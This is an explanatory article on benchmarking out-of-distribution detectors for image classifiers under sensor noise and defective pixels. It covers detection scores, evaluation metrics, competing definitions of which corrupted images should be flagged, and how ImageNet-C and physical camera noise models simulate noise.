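# Benchmarking out-of-distribution detection under sensor noise and defective pixels

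## What a sensor-corruption benchmark measures

An image classifier assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much a picture differs from the classifier's training data and flags the picture when the score passes a threshold. A sensor-corruption benchmark tests both on damaged pictures. Researchers start from clean photographs and apply a corruption, which is a computed change that imitates damage in capture, processing or transmission, such as grain from a dim scene or scattered pixels stuck at one colour. They usually apply each corruption at a few fixed strengths, called severity levels. Then they count how many of the damaged pictures the classifier still gets right and how many the detector flags.

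A classifier returns a class for every picture, even one that shows something outside its list of classes or is too damaged to read. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. A detector is used to flag such pictures so that the system can pass them to a person or fall back on more cautious behaviour. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, name sensor failure among the events a detector might catch.

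### Confidence, score and threshold

The classifiers in these tests are neural networks whose last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these numbers is the classifier's confidence.

If a classifier gives dog, cat and car logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax turns them into 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so it answers "dog" with 84% confidence. Raising the dog logit from 4 to 6 increases the confidence to 98%. Softmax uses the exponential function, which grows quickly, and Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence they saw to this. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But they also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs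 than on inputs the classifier gets right. Confidence is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of being correct, but a detector can still use it because it only needs to rank images from familiar to unfamiliar.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detectors, describes the general form of a detector using a score S and a threshold λ that depends on the case. The detector flags a picture *x* if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. Some papers use a score that is high for familiar pictures, and multiplying that score by −1 puts the same detector in this form.

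### Where the score comes from

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute S. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) sorts detectors by whether they observe the network's outputs, its intermediate values, or the incoming image.

Softmax confidence, the simplest detector that uses the network's outputs, flags an image when the largest softmax value is low. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which adds two steps. It divides all logits by a large constant, the temperature (1,000 in one of the paper's main examples), and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top softmax value. The shift tends to raise that value more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. The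 energy score instead takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy score but not the softmax values, so the energy score retains information about the overall size of the logits.

Other detectors use the feature vector, the list of numbers that a layer near the end of the network computes before the logits. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from this vector to the nearest class average, giving less weight to directions in which the training features vary more. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest feature vectors from the training images. An activation-range monitor records the lowest and highest values that each unit in a hidden layer produced during training, and flags any image that pushes a unit outside its range.

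Reconstruction-error methods train a separate network to reproduce images of the known classes, and treat a large difference between a picture and its reproduction as a sign of something unfamiliar. The last family of methods uses a large vision model already trained on a broad collection of images. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) pass both the training images and the new image through such a model and compare the feature vectors. One of their scores is the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the new image and all the training images. Others fit a probability density to the training features and evaluate it at the new image's vector. None of these scores requires access to the classifier's internals, which matters when a supplier delivers the classifier as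 a sealed product.

How each family reacts to noise is a separate matter, and the description of a method is a weak guide to it.

### Two ways for a picture to be unfamiliar

Two kinds of shift can make an image unfamiliar to a classifier trained on clean daylight pictures of dogs, cats and cars. A grainy night photograph of a dog shows covariate shift, because the image looks different but still contains a class the classifier learned. A crisp photograph of a bicycle shows semantic shift, because bicycles are not one of those classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so an image can show either one or, like a grainy photograph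 of a bicycle, both.

Sensor noise and pixel faults are covariate shifts, at least while the subject remains recognisable. Most of the OOD literature studies semantic shifts. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Their formal definition, however, calls a distribution OOD if almost all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. Read literally, this definition would also cover heavily corrupted images of dogs if every training photograph was clean.

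*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that methods designed to detect new classes respond largely to covariate shift, so they easily mistake altered images of known classes for OOD data. If the unknown-class images in a test also come from a different source than the known-class images, a high score may reflect the difference in source more than the new classes.

Older OOD detection results on "noise" can refer to images of pure noise rather than noisy photographs. Liang and colleagues include a Gaussian noise set among their OOD data, in which every colour value of every pixel is an independent random draw. Hendrycks and Gimpel used similar images. Rejecting such images does not show that a detector can spot a grainy photograph.

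### How a camera forms an image

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) divide a camera into a lens, a body, a colour filter, an image sensor and an image signal processor. The lens focuses light on the sensor, a silicon chip with millions of receivers called photosites. Photosites register only brightness, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters called the Bayer filter. In each two-by-two block, two photosites sit under green, one under red and one under blue. Each photosite converts incoming light into an electrical charge proportional to the number of photons, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns the charges into the values that make up the raw image.

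The image signal processor then produces the finished picture. Each pixel records only one colour, so the processor estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels, a step called demosaicing. It also reduces noise, adjusts sharpness, corrects lens distortion and compresses the file.

Noise enters at several points along this path. Light arrives as separate photons, so the count at a photosite varies between exposures even when the scene does not change. This variation is called shot noise. The electronics that amplify and digitise the charge add more random variation. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark, links Gaussian noise to low light. It links impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with wrong values, to bit errors in the digital data. Ceccarelli and Secci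 also list a noise failure at the image signal processor, where missing noise reduction leaves grain from the earlier stages in the finished picture.

Pixel defects start at the sensor, before the image is processed. A dead pixel gives no signal and appears black. A stuck pixel gives the same value whatever the light, and a hot pixel adds a false signal that grows with exposure time. In the raw image, each defect affects one colour value at one position. Demosaicing then uses that faulty value to estimate the missing colours of neighbouring pixels, so the defect can become a small coloured blot, which noise reduction and compression may alter further. A benchmark that adds bad pixels to a finished photograph does not reproduce these processing effects.

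### Counting right and wrong warnings

Suppose a test contains 200 images that the detector should flag and 1,000 that it should accept, the same one-to-five ratio that Hendrycks and colleagues used in their experiments. The image counts below are invented and grouped by the detector's score.

| Detector's score | Images it should flag | Images it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 50 |
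| Middle | 70 | 250 |
| Low | 10 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 1,000 |

Someone has to sort the images into the two columns before any rate exists, and a dog with mild grain could go into either.

With the threshold between "high" and "middle", the detector flags 120 of the 200 images it should flag, a true-positive rate of 60%. It also flags 50 of the 1,000 images it should accept, a false-alarm rate of 5%. With the threshold between "middle" and "low", the true-positive rate rises to 95% (190 of 200) and the false-alarm rate to 30% (300 of 1,000). A true-positive rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every image has a true-positive rate of 100%.

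AUROC covers all thresholds at once. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen image from the "should flag" column scores higher than one from the "should accept" column. The table gives 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 such pairs. The "should flag" image scores higher in 120 × 950 + 70 × 700 = 163,000 of them. In another 30,500 pairs, both images fall in the same band, and these pairs count half. The AUROC is therefore 178,250 / 200,000, or 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

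AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can be high even when the raw confidence looks useless. The digit classifier that gave random noise an average confidence of 91% still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. A detector's AUROC on one dataset is also a poor guide to its performance on others. On the harder of their unknown-class tests, Zhang and colleagues found that nearest neighbours did better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes (90.6% against 88.0%), but worse on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes (71.1% against 76.0%).

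FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is where readers most often go wrong. In the counts above, a "positive" is an image that deserves a flag. Many OOD papers do the opposite and call the in-distribution image the positive. Liang and colleagues do this, as do Keser and colleagues and *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization* (2021). For them the true-positive rate is the share of familiar images that the detector accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of OOD images that it wrongly accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Ferreira and colleagues count the OOD image as the positive. The same invented counts give these readings:

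| Measure | OOD image is the positive | In-distribution image is the positive |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, upper threshold | 120 of 200 = 60% | 950 of 1,000 = 95% |
| False-positive rate, upper threshold | 50 of 1,000 = 5% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| FPR95 | 300 of 1,000 = 30% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The two versions of FPR95 use different thresholds. In the more common version, in-distribution images are the positives, so the threshold must accept 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that are also accepted. If OOD images are the positives, the threshold must flag 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged. Only AUROC stays the same when the positive class is switched because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, reversing both the labels and the sign of the score doesn't change the outcome of any pairwise comparison.

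The two meanings of FPR95 are easy to confuse in published results. For the softmax-confidence detector on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% in one test, which is the share of unfamiliar images the detector failed to flag. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9% over several tests, but this is the share of ordinary CIFAR-10 images that the detector wrongly flagged. The two figures are close by coincidence and do not confirm each other.

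None of these rates depends on how common OOD images are, but the share of flags that are correct does. At the upper threshold, 120 of the detector's 170 flags (71%) are correct. If the stream held only 20 OOD images for every 1,000 ordinary ones, the same detector would raise about 12 correct flags and 50 false ones, so only 19% of its flags would be correct. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which takes this share into account. Because AUPR depends on which group is treated as the positive class, they report it once for each group.

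## Deciding which corrupted images should be flagged

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a noisy photograph of a dog. Some set a corruption target, under which the detector should flag every corrupted image because corruption means something is wrong with the camera. Others set a new-class target, under which the detector should accept corrupted images of known classes and flag only classes the classifier never learned. A third group sets an error target, under which the detector should flag any image the classifier gets wrong, whatever the image looks like.

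The same detector can do well or badly depending on which corrupted images it is supposed to flag. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 noisy images of classes it knows and gets 300 of them wrong. The detector flags 400 of the 1,000, including 250 that the classifier got wrong.

| Target | Should flag | True-positive rate | Should accept | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | 0 | undefined |
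| New class | 0 | undefined | 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 = 40% |
| Error | 300 | 250 of 300 = 83% | 700 | 150 of 700 = 21% |

Under the corruption target, all 400 flags are correct and the detector misses 600 images. Under the new-class target, all 400 flags are false alarms, and the true-positive rate is undefined because the test contains no images of new classes. Under the error target, the detector catches most of the classifier's mistakes but also discards 21% of its correct answers. The classifier is right on 550 of the 600 remaining images, so its accuracy rises from 70% on all images to 92% on accepted images.

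A detector that flagged exactly the 300 errors would be perfect under the error target but would have a true-positive rate of 30% under the corruption target.

### The corruption target

Flagging every corrupted image suits an operator who wants to know that a camera needs cleaning or replacing, even while the classifier still performs well. It also makes labelling simple, because researchers apply the corruption themselves and so know which images have it. The labels stay the same for every classifier. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, report that most work on detecting covariate shift has used OOD test sets made by altering ordinary test images.

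*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) formally defines the shift to be detected. A low-pass filter splits each image into a coarse part and the remaining fine detail. Under covariate shift, the coarse parts follow roughly the same distribution as in training, but the distribution of fine detail for a given coarse part changes. Grain and isolated bad pixels fit this definition fairly well, but a large change in brightness fits it badly because it also alters the coarse part.

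The main difficulty is deciding how much corruption makes an image OOD, since every photograph contains some shot noise. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with brightness. Their network classified 94% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at a factor of 3 and 38% at a factor of 4. These figures don't establish the point at which the images become OOD. If the detector flagged every image at factor 2, it would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

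They also cite earlier evidence that even ordinary test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images (the smallest convex region containing them all). On a strict reading, then, only the training images are unquestionably in-distribution.

### The new-class target and full-spectrum detection

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that detectors should flag only images of new classes. A classifier should generalise beyond its training images, and rewarding a detector for rejecting a grainy but recognisable image of a dog works against that. Full-spectrum detection therefore adds images with covariate shift to the test and counts them as in-distribution.

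Including covariate-shifted images that the detector should accept can lower its score severely. In one of the paper's three benchmarks, a network learns handwritten digits from MNIST. Without covariate-shifted images, softmax confidence separated MNIST digits from images of letters with an AUROC of 88.8%. The full-spectrum test adds digits from scanned post and photographed house numbers, all of which the detector should accept. The AUROC then fell to 32.5%, which means that a digit received a lower confidence score than a letter more often than not.

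A cruder score shows why the original test was too easy. It uses only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which capture an image's style but little of its content. On the two unknown-class datasets closest to MNIST, this score averaged 99.8% without the extra digits and 70.3% with them.

Another of the benchmarks includes corruption relevant to sensor tests. Its classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, and its in-distribution test images include CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted copy of the CIFAR-10 images, and photographs of the same ten classes from ImageNet. Detection by softmax confidence averaged 71.6% against new classes from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. OpenOOD's figure of 88.0%, given earlier, came from the same two datasets without covariate-shifted images, though the two experiments also differ in other details. The benchmark also puts corrupted images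 of new classes on the OOD side, so a detector can't succeed by detecting corruption alone.

The paper's own detector, SEM, tries to subtract the style of an image from its score:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here p(x) is the probability density of the network's final features, which mix content and style, and p(xₙ) is the density of the first-layer statistics. The subtraction leaves only content if content and style are independent, which is a strong assumption because ships, for example, usually appear against water. SEM averaged 75.7% on the CIFAR-10 test, a modest gain over softmax confidence. It also accepted 99.7% of the MNIST digits in that test at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, although digits look nothing like the ten known classes.

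OpenOOD v1.5 extends the approach to ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues add three datasets to the in-distribution data: ImageNet-C for corruptions, ImageNet-R for changes of style such as drawings, and ImageNet-V2 for newly collected ordinary photographs. They draw 10,000 ImageNet-C images evenly from the 75 combinations of 15 corruption types and five severity levels. They report that full-spectrum detection is a significant challenge for every current method. But only three of the 15 corruption types are noise, so a full-spectrum result mostly measures tolerance of other changes.

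The new-class target gives a detector no credit for catching the classifier's mistakes on known classes. In the worked example, the 250 useful flags count against the detector as much as the 150 harmful ones. The target also depends on a damaged image still showing its original class. Ferreira and colleagues separate noise, which leaves the subject recognisable, from what they call anomalies, such as black frames or images with many displaced pixels. An anomaly no longer has any meaningful content, so it makes little sense to accept it because the original photograph showed a dog.

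### The error target

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should score a detector in a safety-critical system on how well it catches the classifier's wrong answers, because its purpose is to stop them. They define the scope of a classifier *f* as the set of inputs where its answer *f*(x) equals the true label Ω(x). Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging every input outside that set. For images of new classes, this matches the new-class target, because the classifier cannot answer correctly. The two targets differ for images of known classes, because a classifier can mislabel a clean image and correctly label a corrupted one.

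To find out how much this matters, they asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They knew which images came from the altered or unfamiliar datasets, so they could simulate one by flagging all of those images and nothing else.

The experiment used three datasets of known classes, each paired with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with covariate shifts and three with adversarial attacks (small changes computed to fool the network). Testing each pairing on two network designs gave 54 scenarios. The covariate shifts were brightness, blur and pixelation, so the results do not directly measure detection under sensor noise.

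Even on new classes, a perfect OOD detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary test images, which it accepts by definition. It caught a smaller share under covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

In a test with 10,000 clean images and a brightened copy of each at factor 3, the classifier makes about 630 errors on the clean images and 4,480 on the brightened ones. A perfect OOD detector flags all the brightened copies and none of the clean images. It catches 88% of the errors, but 55% of its flags fall on correct answers. If the test had only 1,000 brightened images, the detector would catch 42% of the errors, because most errors would be the 630 on clean images. The percentages in such experiments therefore depend heavily on the mix of clean and corrupted images.

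Guérin and colleagues warn that very good OOD results can give a "false impression of safety", because a detector can score 100% on OOD detection while the model it monitors regularly makes errors on images that look normal.

They also compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios and found that their ranking depended on which of the two targets was used. Outside-the-Box, an activation-range monitor, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on OOD detection. The benefits of ReAct, which clips unusually high values in the network's last layer, were clearest under the error target. Someone who chose a detector from its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

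Aiming to flag the classifier's errors also changes how to build a detector. Most detectors learn what is normal from all the training images, including the few that the classifier gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues removed those images before fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of flags that were correct stayed close to 68%.

Later work on runtime monitoring has adopted the idea. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the error target because it avoids defining what is OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the scope more loosely, as the inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate or safe. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term differently. There, an image is out of model scope if the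 network's internal representation lacks the features that its output normally relies on, so an image can be out of scope even when the output is correct.

Under the error target, a detector should flag only the images that the classifier gets wrong. A weakness of this target is that it counts lucky guesses as correct answers. A classifier with ten equally common classes that answers "dog" to every black frame will be right about 10% of the time, and the detector is then penalised for flagging the frames it got right. The labels also depend on the classifier, so if engineers retrain it, some images move from "should flag" to "should accept" and the engineers have to score the detector again. Images from a failing camera also shouldn't be flagged under this target until the classifier starts to make mistakes.

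### Scoring each alarm twice

Ferreira and colleagues avoid choosing by judging each decision of the detector once as OOD detection and once as an avoided error. For a flagged image of a known class, the rules are:

| Image | Classifier's answer | As OOD detection | As an avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | False positive | False positive |
| Clean | Wrong | False positive | True positive |
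| Corrupted | Right | True positive | False positive |
| Corrupted | Wrong | True positive | True positive |

If the detector accepts the image, a would-be true positive counts as a false negative, and a would-be false positive counts as a true negative. New classes are an exception. Flagging an image from a new class always counts as a true positive, and accepting one always counts as a false negative, because it is unsafe to let the classifier handle a class it was not trained on.

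In the worked example, the detector has 400 true positives and 600 false negatives when judged on OOD detection. When judged on avoiding errors, it has 250 true positives, 150 false positives, 50 false negatives and 550 true negatives. Such counts can be summarised with the Matthews correlation coefficient, as Ferreira and colleagues do. It runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). The coefficient is 0.58 for avoiding errors but undefined for OOD detection, because the example has no clean images. Testing OOD detection this way therefore requires some clean images. The three detectors Ferreira and colleagues tested often scored close to chance.

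The double score shows disagreements, but it still depends on the choice of where corruption begins. The benchmark includes corruptions at the mildest of five levels, so the OOD score penalizes a detector for accepting a barely altered image, even when the image is classified correctly.

### Predicting the error rate of a batch

An aging or dirty camera degrades every image it takes, so a monitor can assess images together rather than one at a time. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) average the detector's score over a batch of images and use a small neural network to predict the classifier's current error rate from that average. The system raises an alert if the predicted rate exceeds a chosen limit.

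To train and test this second network, they used 19 types of corruption, each at five severity levels. Six types provided 30 labelled batches for training and validation, and the other 13 provided 65 batches for testing, so none of the test corruptions were used in training. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different splits. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true error rates in percentage points, followed in brackets by the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large gaps. The food classifier distinguishes 46 dishes.

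| Score | Food, trained from scratch | Food, pre-trained network | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.8 (20.5) | 6.4 (7.9) | 4.6 (6.3) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 15.3 (19.7) | 5.8 (7.2) | 4.0 (5.3) |
| Cosine similarity | 6.6 (8.2) | 6.1 (7.5) | 3.8 (4.7) |
| ODIN | 14.7 (17.4) | 8.9 (10.8) | 9.1 (12.3) |
| Mahalanobis, summed over layers | 15.3 (18.4) | 15.6 (18.9) | 15.1 (18.5) |
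| Proxy-A distance | 16.3 (19.2) | 17.5 (20.5) | 11.0 (12.9) |

Monte Carlo dropout averages the network's confidence over several runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. The cosine method compares the feature vector with a reference direction for each class and requires changing the network's last layer. It was the most consistent of the six methods, and on ImageNet its predictions were off by less than four points on average.

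Measuring how much images have changed is a different task from measuring how much the change hurts the classifier. Proxy-A distance shows this most clearly. It trains a separate classifier to tell new images from clean ones and uses that classifier's success as a measure of how much the images have changed. This is close to the corruption target, but it predicted the error rate poorly. The Mahalanobis detector also did badly. Techapanurak and Okatani explain that it can treat an image as an anomaly even when the network classifies it correctly.

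They also checked whether a predictor fitted on simulated corruptions works when the images change for real. They trained a classifier on product pictures from Amazon, fitted the predictor on corrupted copies, and tested it on photographs of the same 31 classes from a digital SLR camera and a webcam. With a network trained from scratch, the cosine method was off by 5.6 points on average and softmax confidence by 12.1. With a pre-trained network, the average errors were 8.5 and 10.6. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test used only 18 batches of 50 images and the photographs differed from the product pictures in more than the camera.

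The approach cannot identify which image in a batch the classifier got wrong. It works best as an alarm for maintenance or retraining, and it needs labelled images to fit the predictor.

### Does detecting new classes make a classifier less robust?

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors on images of new classes and on corrupted images from ImageNet-C. For all seven, any threshold that rejected a large share of the new-class images also rejected a large share of the corrupted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

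Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Best of Both Worlds* that out-of-distribution detection can also harm the classifier itself. Many strong detectors retrain the classifier to be uncertain about extra images from other classes. If that uncertainty spreads to noisy images of known classes, the classifier becomes less accurate on them.

They support the claim with a theorem for detectors based on softmax confidence:

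error on noisy images ≥ C − √2 · E[L − log K]^(1/2) − 2d

The error is the classifier's average cross-entropy loss, K is the number of classes, and E averages the detection loss L over new-class images. C is a constant that depends on the data and the type of network, and d measures how differently networks of that type can behave on noisy images and on new-class images. L reaches its lowest value, log K, when the network gives every class the same probability. Training for detection lowers L towards that value, which shrinks the middle term and raises the minimum possible error on noisy images.

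If d is large, the minimum can fall below zero, and then the theorem rules nothing out. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice, because new-class images are so varied that some will resemble images from known classes. That is plausible, but how restrictive the theorem is in a given case has to be tested empirically.

The experiments added Gaussian noise to the test images. Each table cell gives the classifier's accuracy under noise, followed by FPR95, which here means the share of new-class images that the detector wrongly accepts.

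| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 87.4% / 42.0% | 56.0% / 74.6% | 74.8% / 58.2% |
| Retrained for uncertain answers | 72.6% / 6.6% | 45.5% / 22.3% | 74.8% / 53.6% |
| Retrained for the energy score | 79.0% / 3.6% | 48.1% / 13.5% | 73.3% / 59.7% |
| Their method, DUL | 88.0% / 5.9% | 56.3% / 12.5% | 75.6% / 49.1% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, retraining greatly improved detection but lowered accuracy under noise by 8 to 15 points. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points and improved detection only slightly or not at all.

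The results also depend on the choice of extra images and the strength of the retraining. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues used a different set of extra images to retrain the CIFAR-10 classifier to give uncertain answers, accuracy under noise was 80.5% instead of 72.6%, although FPR95 rose to 11.6%. In retraining for the energy score, the weakest setting cut FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% without increasing the error rate under noise. Stronger settings cut FPR95 to 6.1% but raised that error rate from 9.5% to 24.4%.

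The conflict does not apply in the same way to a detector that only uses the outputs of a trained classifier. Such a detector does not change the classifier's predictions, so all the methods of this kind in the CIFAR-10 test had the same 87.4% accuracy. They also had much higher FPR95 values, between 32% and 42%.

DUL (decoupled uncertainty learning) tries to keep detector training from disrupting classification by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The network's outputs describe a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With three classes, the parameters (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both give average probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, but the second distribution is more spread out. DUL increases this spread on the extra images used in training while keeping the average probabilities nearly constant. The detector can then use the spread as its score,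 and the classifier's predictions hardly change. The method still needs extra images for training.

Results from OpenOOD v1.5 also suggest that robustness and detection can improve together. Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix, a training method designed to make classifiers more robust by blending several altered copies of each image. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 77.6%, and the AUROC of softmax confidence on the harder new classes from 76.0% to 77.5%. Other methods of this type had mixed effects on the standard tests. For example, training on images with altered styles lowered both figures.

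## Simulating sensor noise

To simulate sensor noise, many researchers use ImageNet-C or apply its noise formulas to other images. Both methods add the noise to finished photographs, whereas in a real camera the noise arises at the sensor and the camera then processes it together with the picture.

### How ImageNet-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall into four groups, and each group has one extra type for tuning.

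| Group | Test corruptions | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same level. Each image gets its own fog cloud, for example.

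Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because a network trained on them would seem more robust than it is. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and ask anyone who does train on the test corruptions to say so clearly.

They also released versions for smaller images, including CIFAR-10-C. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the CIFAR version contains 19 corruption types because it includes the four extra ones. Someone who tunes a method on speckle noise should therefore leave it out of a CIFAR-10-C test.

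The later dataset ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar") contains ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from the original 15. They include brown noise, which varies smoothly across the image, and blue noise, which is concentrated in fine detail. ImageNet-3DCC uses scene geometry to make some corruptions more realistic, and adds low-light noise and ISO noise (the grain of a high sensitivity setting). CCC applies corruptions in pairs and gradually changes their strength. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) still uses the original 15 types for all its corruption tests of segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and adds the ImageNet-3DCC types only for object detectors.

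### The four noise formulas

YAMLE, a Python library for machine learning, includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. In the formulas below, x is the clean value of one colour at one pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, y is the noisy value, and z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. "Clip" means replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1.

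- **Gaussian noise:** y = clip(x + σz). The standard deviation σ is the same for every pixel.
- **Shot noise:** y = clip(N / c), where N is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean c·x. The photon scale c is the average count for a white pixel, so a lower c gives stronger noise.
- **Impulse noise:** with probability p, y is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Otherwise y = x.
- **Speckle noise:** y = clip(x + σxz). The noise is proportional to the brightness of the pixel.

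The code draws noise separately for each colour of each pixel, so all four types produce coloured noise. For example, a grey pixel turns blue-green if it loses only its red value. Impulse noise therefore affects a larger fraction of pixels than p. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (2021) used p = 0.09, which changes 9% of the colour values but at least one value in about 25% of pixels (1 − 0.91³).

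For a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5), Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 has a standard deviation of about 20 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Shot noise with c = 60 gives this pixel an average count of 30. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, here 5.5, and dividing by 60 gives 0.09, or about 23 steps. The next table compares these settings with speckle noise at σ = 0.15, before clipping. All three are the mildest settings for full-size images.

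| Clean value | Gaussian | Shot | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.122 | 0.135 |

The three noise types are about equally strong at mid-grey but differ widely in dark areas, where Gaussian noise is more than five times as strong as speckle noise. Two types that look equally severe on average can therefore affect a night scene very differently.

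Standard deviation is also a poor summary of impulse noise. At its mildest setting, p = 0.03, impulse noise has a standard deviation of 0.087 at mid-grey, close to that of the other types, but it leaves 97% of the values unchanged and moves the rest by half the full range.

### How a sensor produces noise

The European Machine Vision Association's 1288 standard for measuring cameras (EMVA, 2021) describes how large each kind of camera noise is. The number of electrons that light releases in a pixel follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 500 electrons on average therefore has shot noise, also called photon noise, with a standard deviation of about 22 electrons. Read noise comes from the electronics and does not depend on the light. Rounding the signal to a whole number adds a small error called quantisation noise.

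The variances of these independent sources add up, which leads to the Poisson-Gaussian model:

variance = a·x + b

Here x is the average raw signal above its level in darkness, a·x is the photon noise, and b is the noise that remains without light. If x is a fraction of full scale and a pixel collects W electrons at full scale, then a = 1/W. If we ignore rounding, b = (r/W)², where r is the read noise in electrons.

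If a pixel collects 1,000 electrons at full scale and has a read noise of 10 electrons, then a = 0.001 and b = 0.0001. At half scale, photon noise contributes a variance of 500 and read noise contributes 100. The total is 600, so the standard deviation is 24.5 electrons, or about 2.4% of full scale. The two variances are equal at a signal of 100 electrons, and read noise is larger below that.

EMVA uses the same relation to measure a camera. The tester photographs an evenly lit surface twice at each of many exposures. Subtracting one picture from the other cancels whatever is the same in both and leaves only random noise. The variance of this noise, plotted against the average brightness, should form a straight line. The line's slope gives the gain K, the number of digital steps per electron, and its height at zero light gives the read noise after a correction for rounding.

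The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C follows this model with a = 0, and the shot noise follows it with a = 1/c and b = 0, where c is the photon scale. A photon scale of 60 therefore corresponds to a sensor that collects only 60 electrons in the brightest areas, which is very few. However, only the mathematical form matches, because the values in a finished photograph are not proportional to the light that reached the sensor.

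Heat also releases electrons in the sensor. This signal, called dark current, grows in proportion to exposure time, and its random variation increases b. Dark current usually rises with temperature. EMVA used to describe the rise as roughly exponential but dropped that formula because many modern sensors don't follow it.

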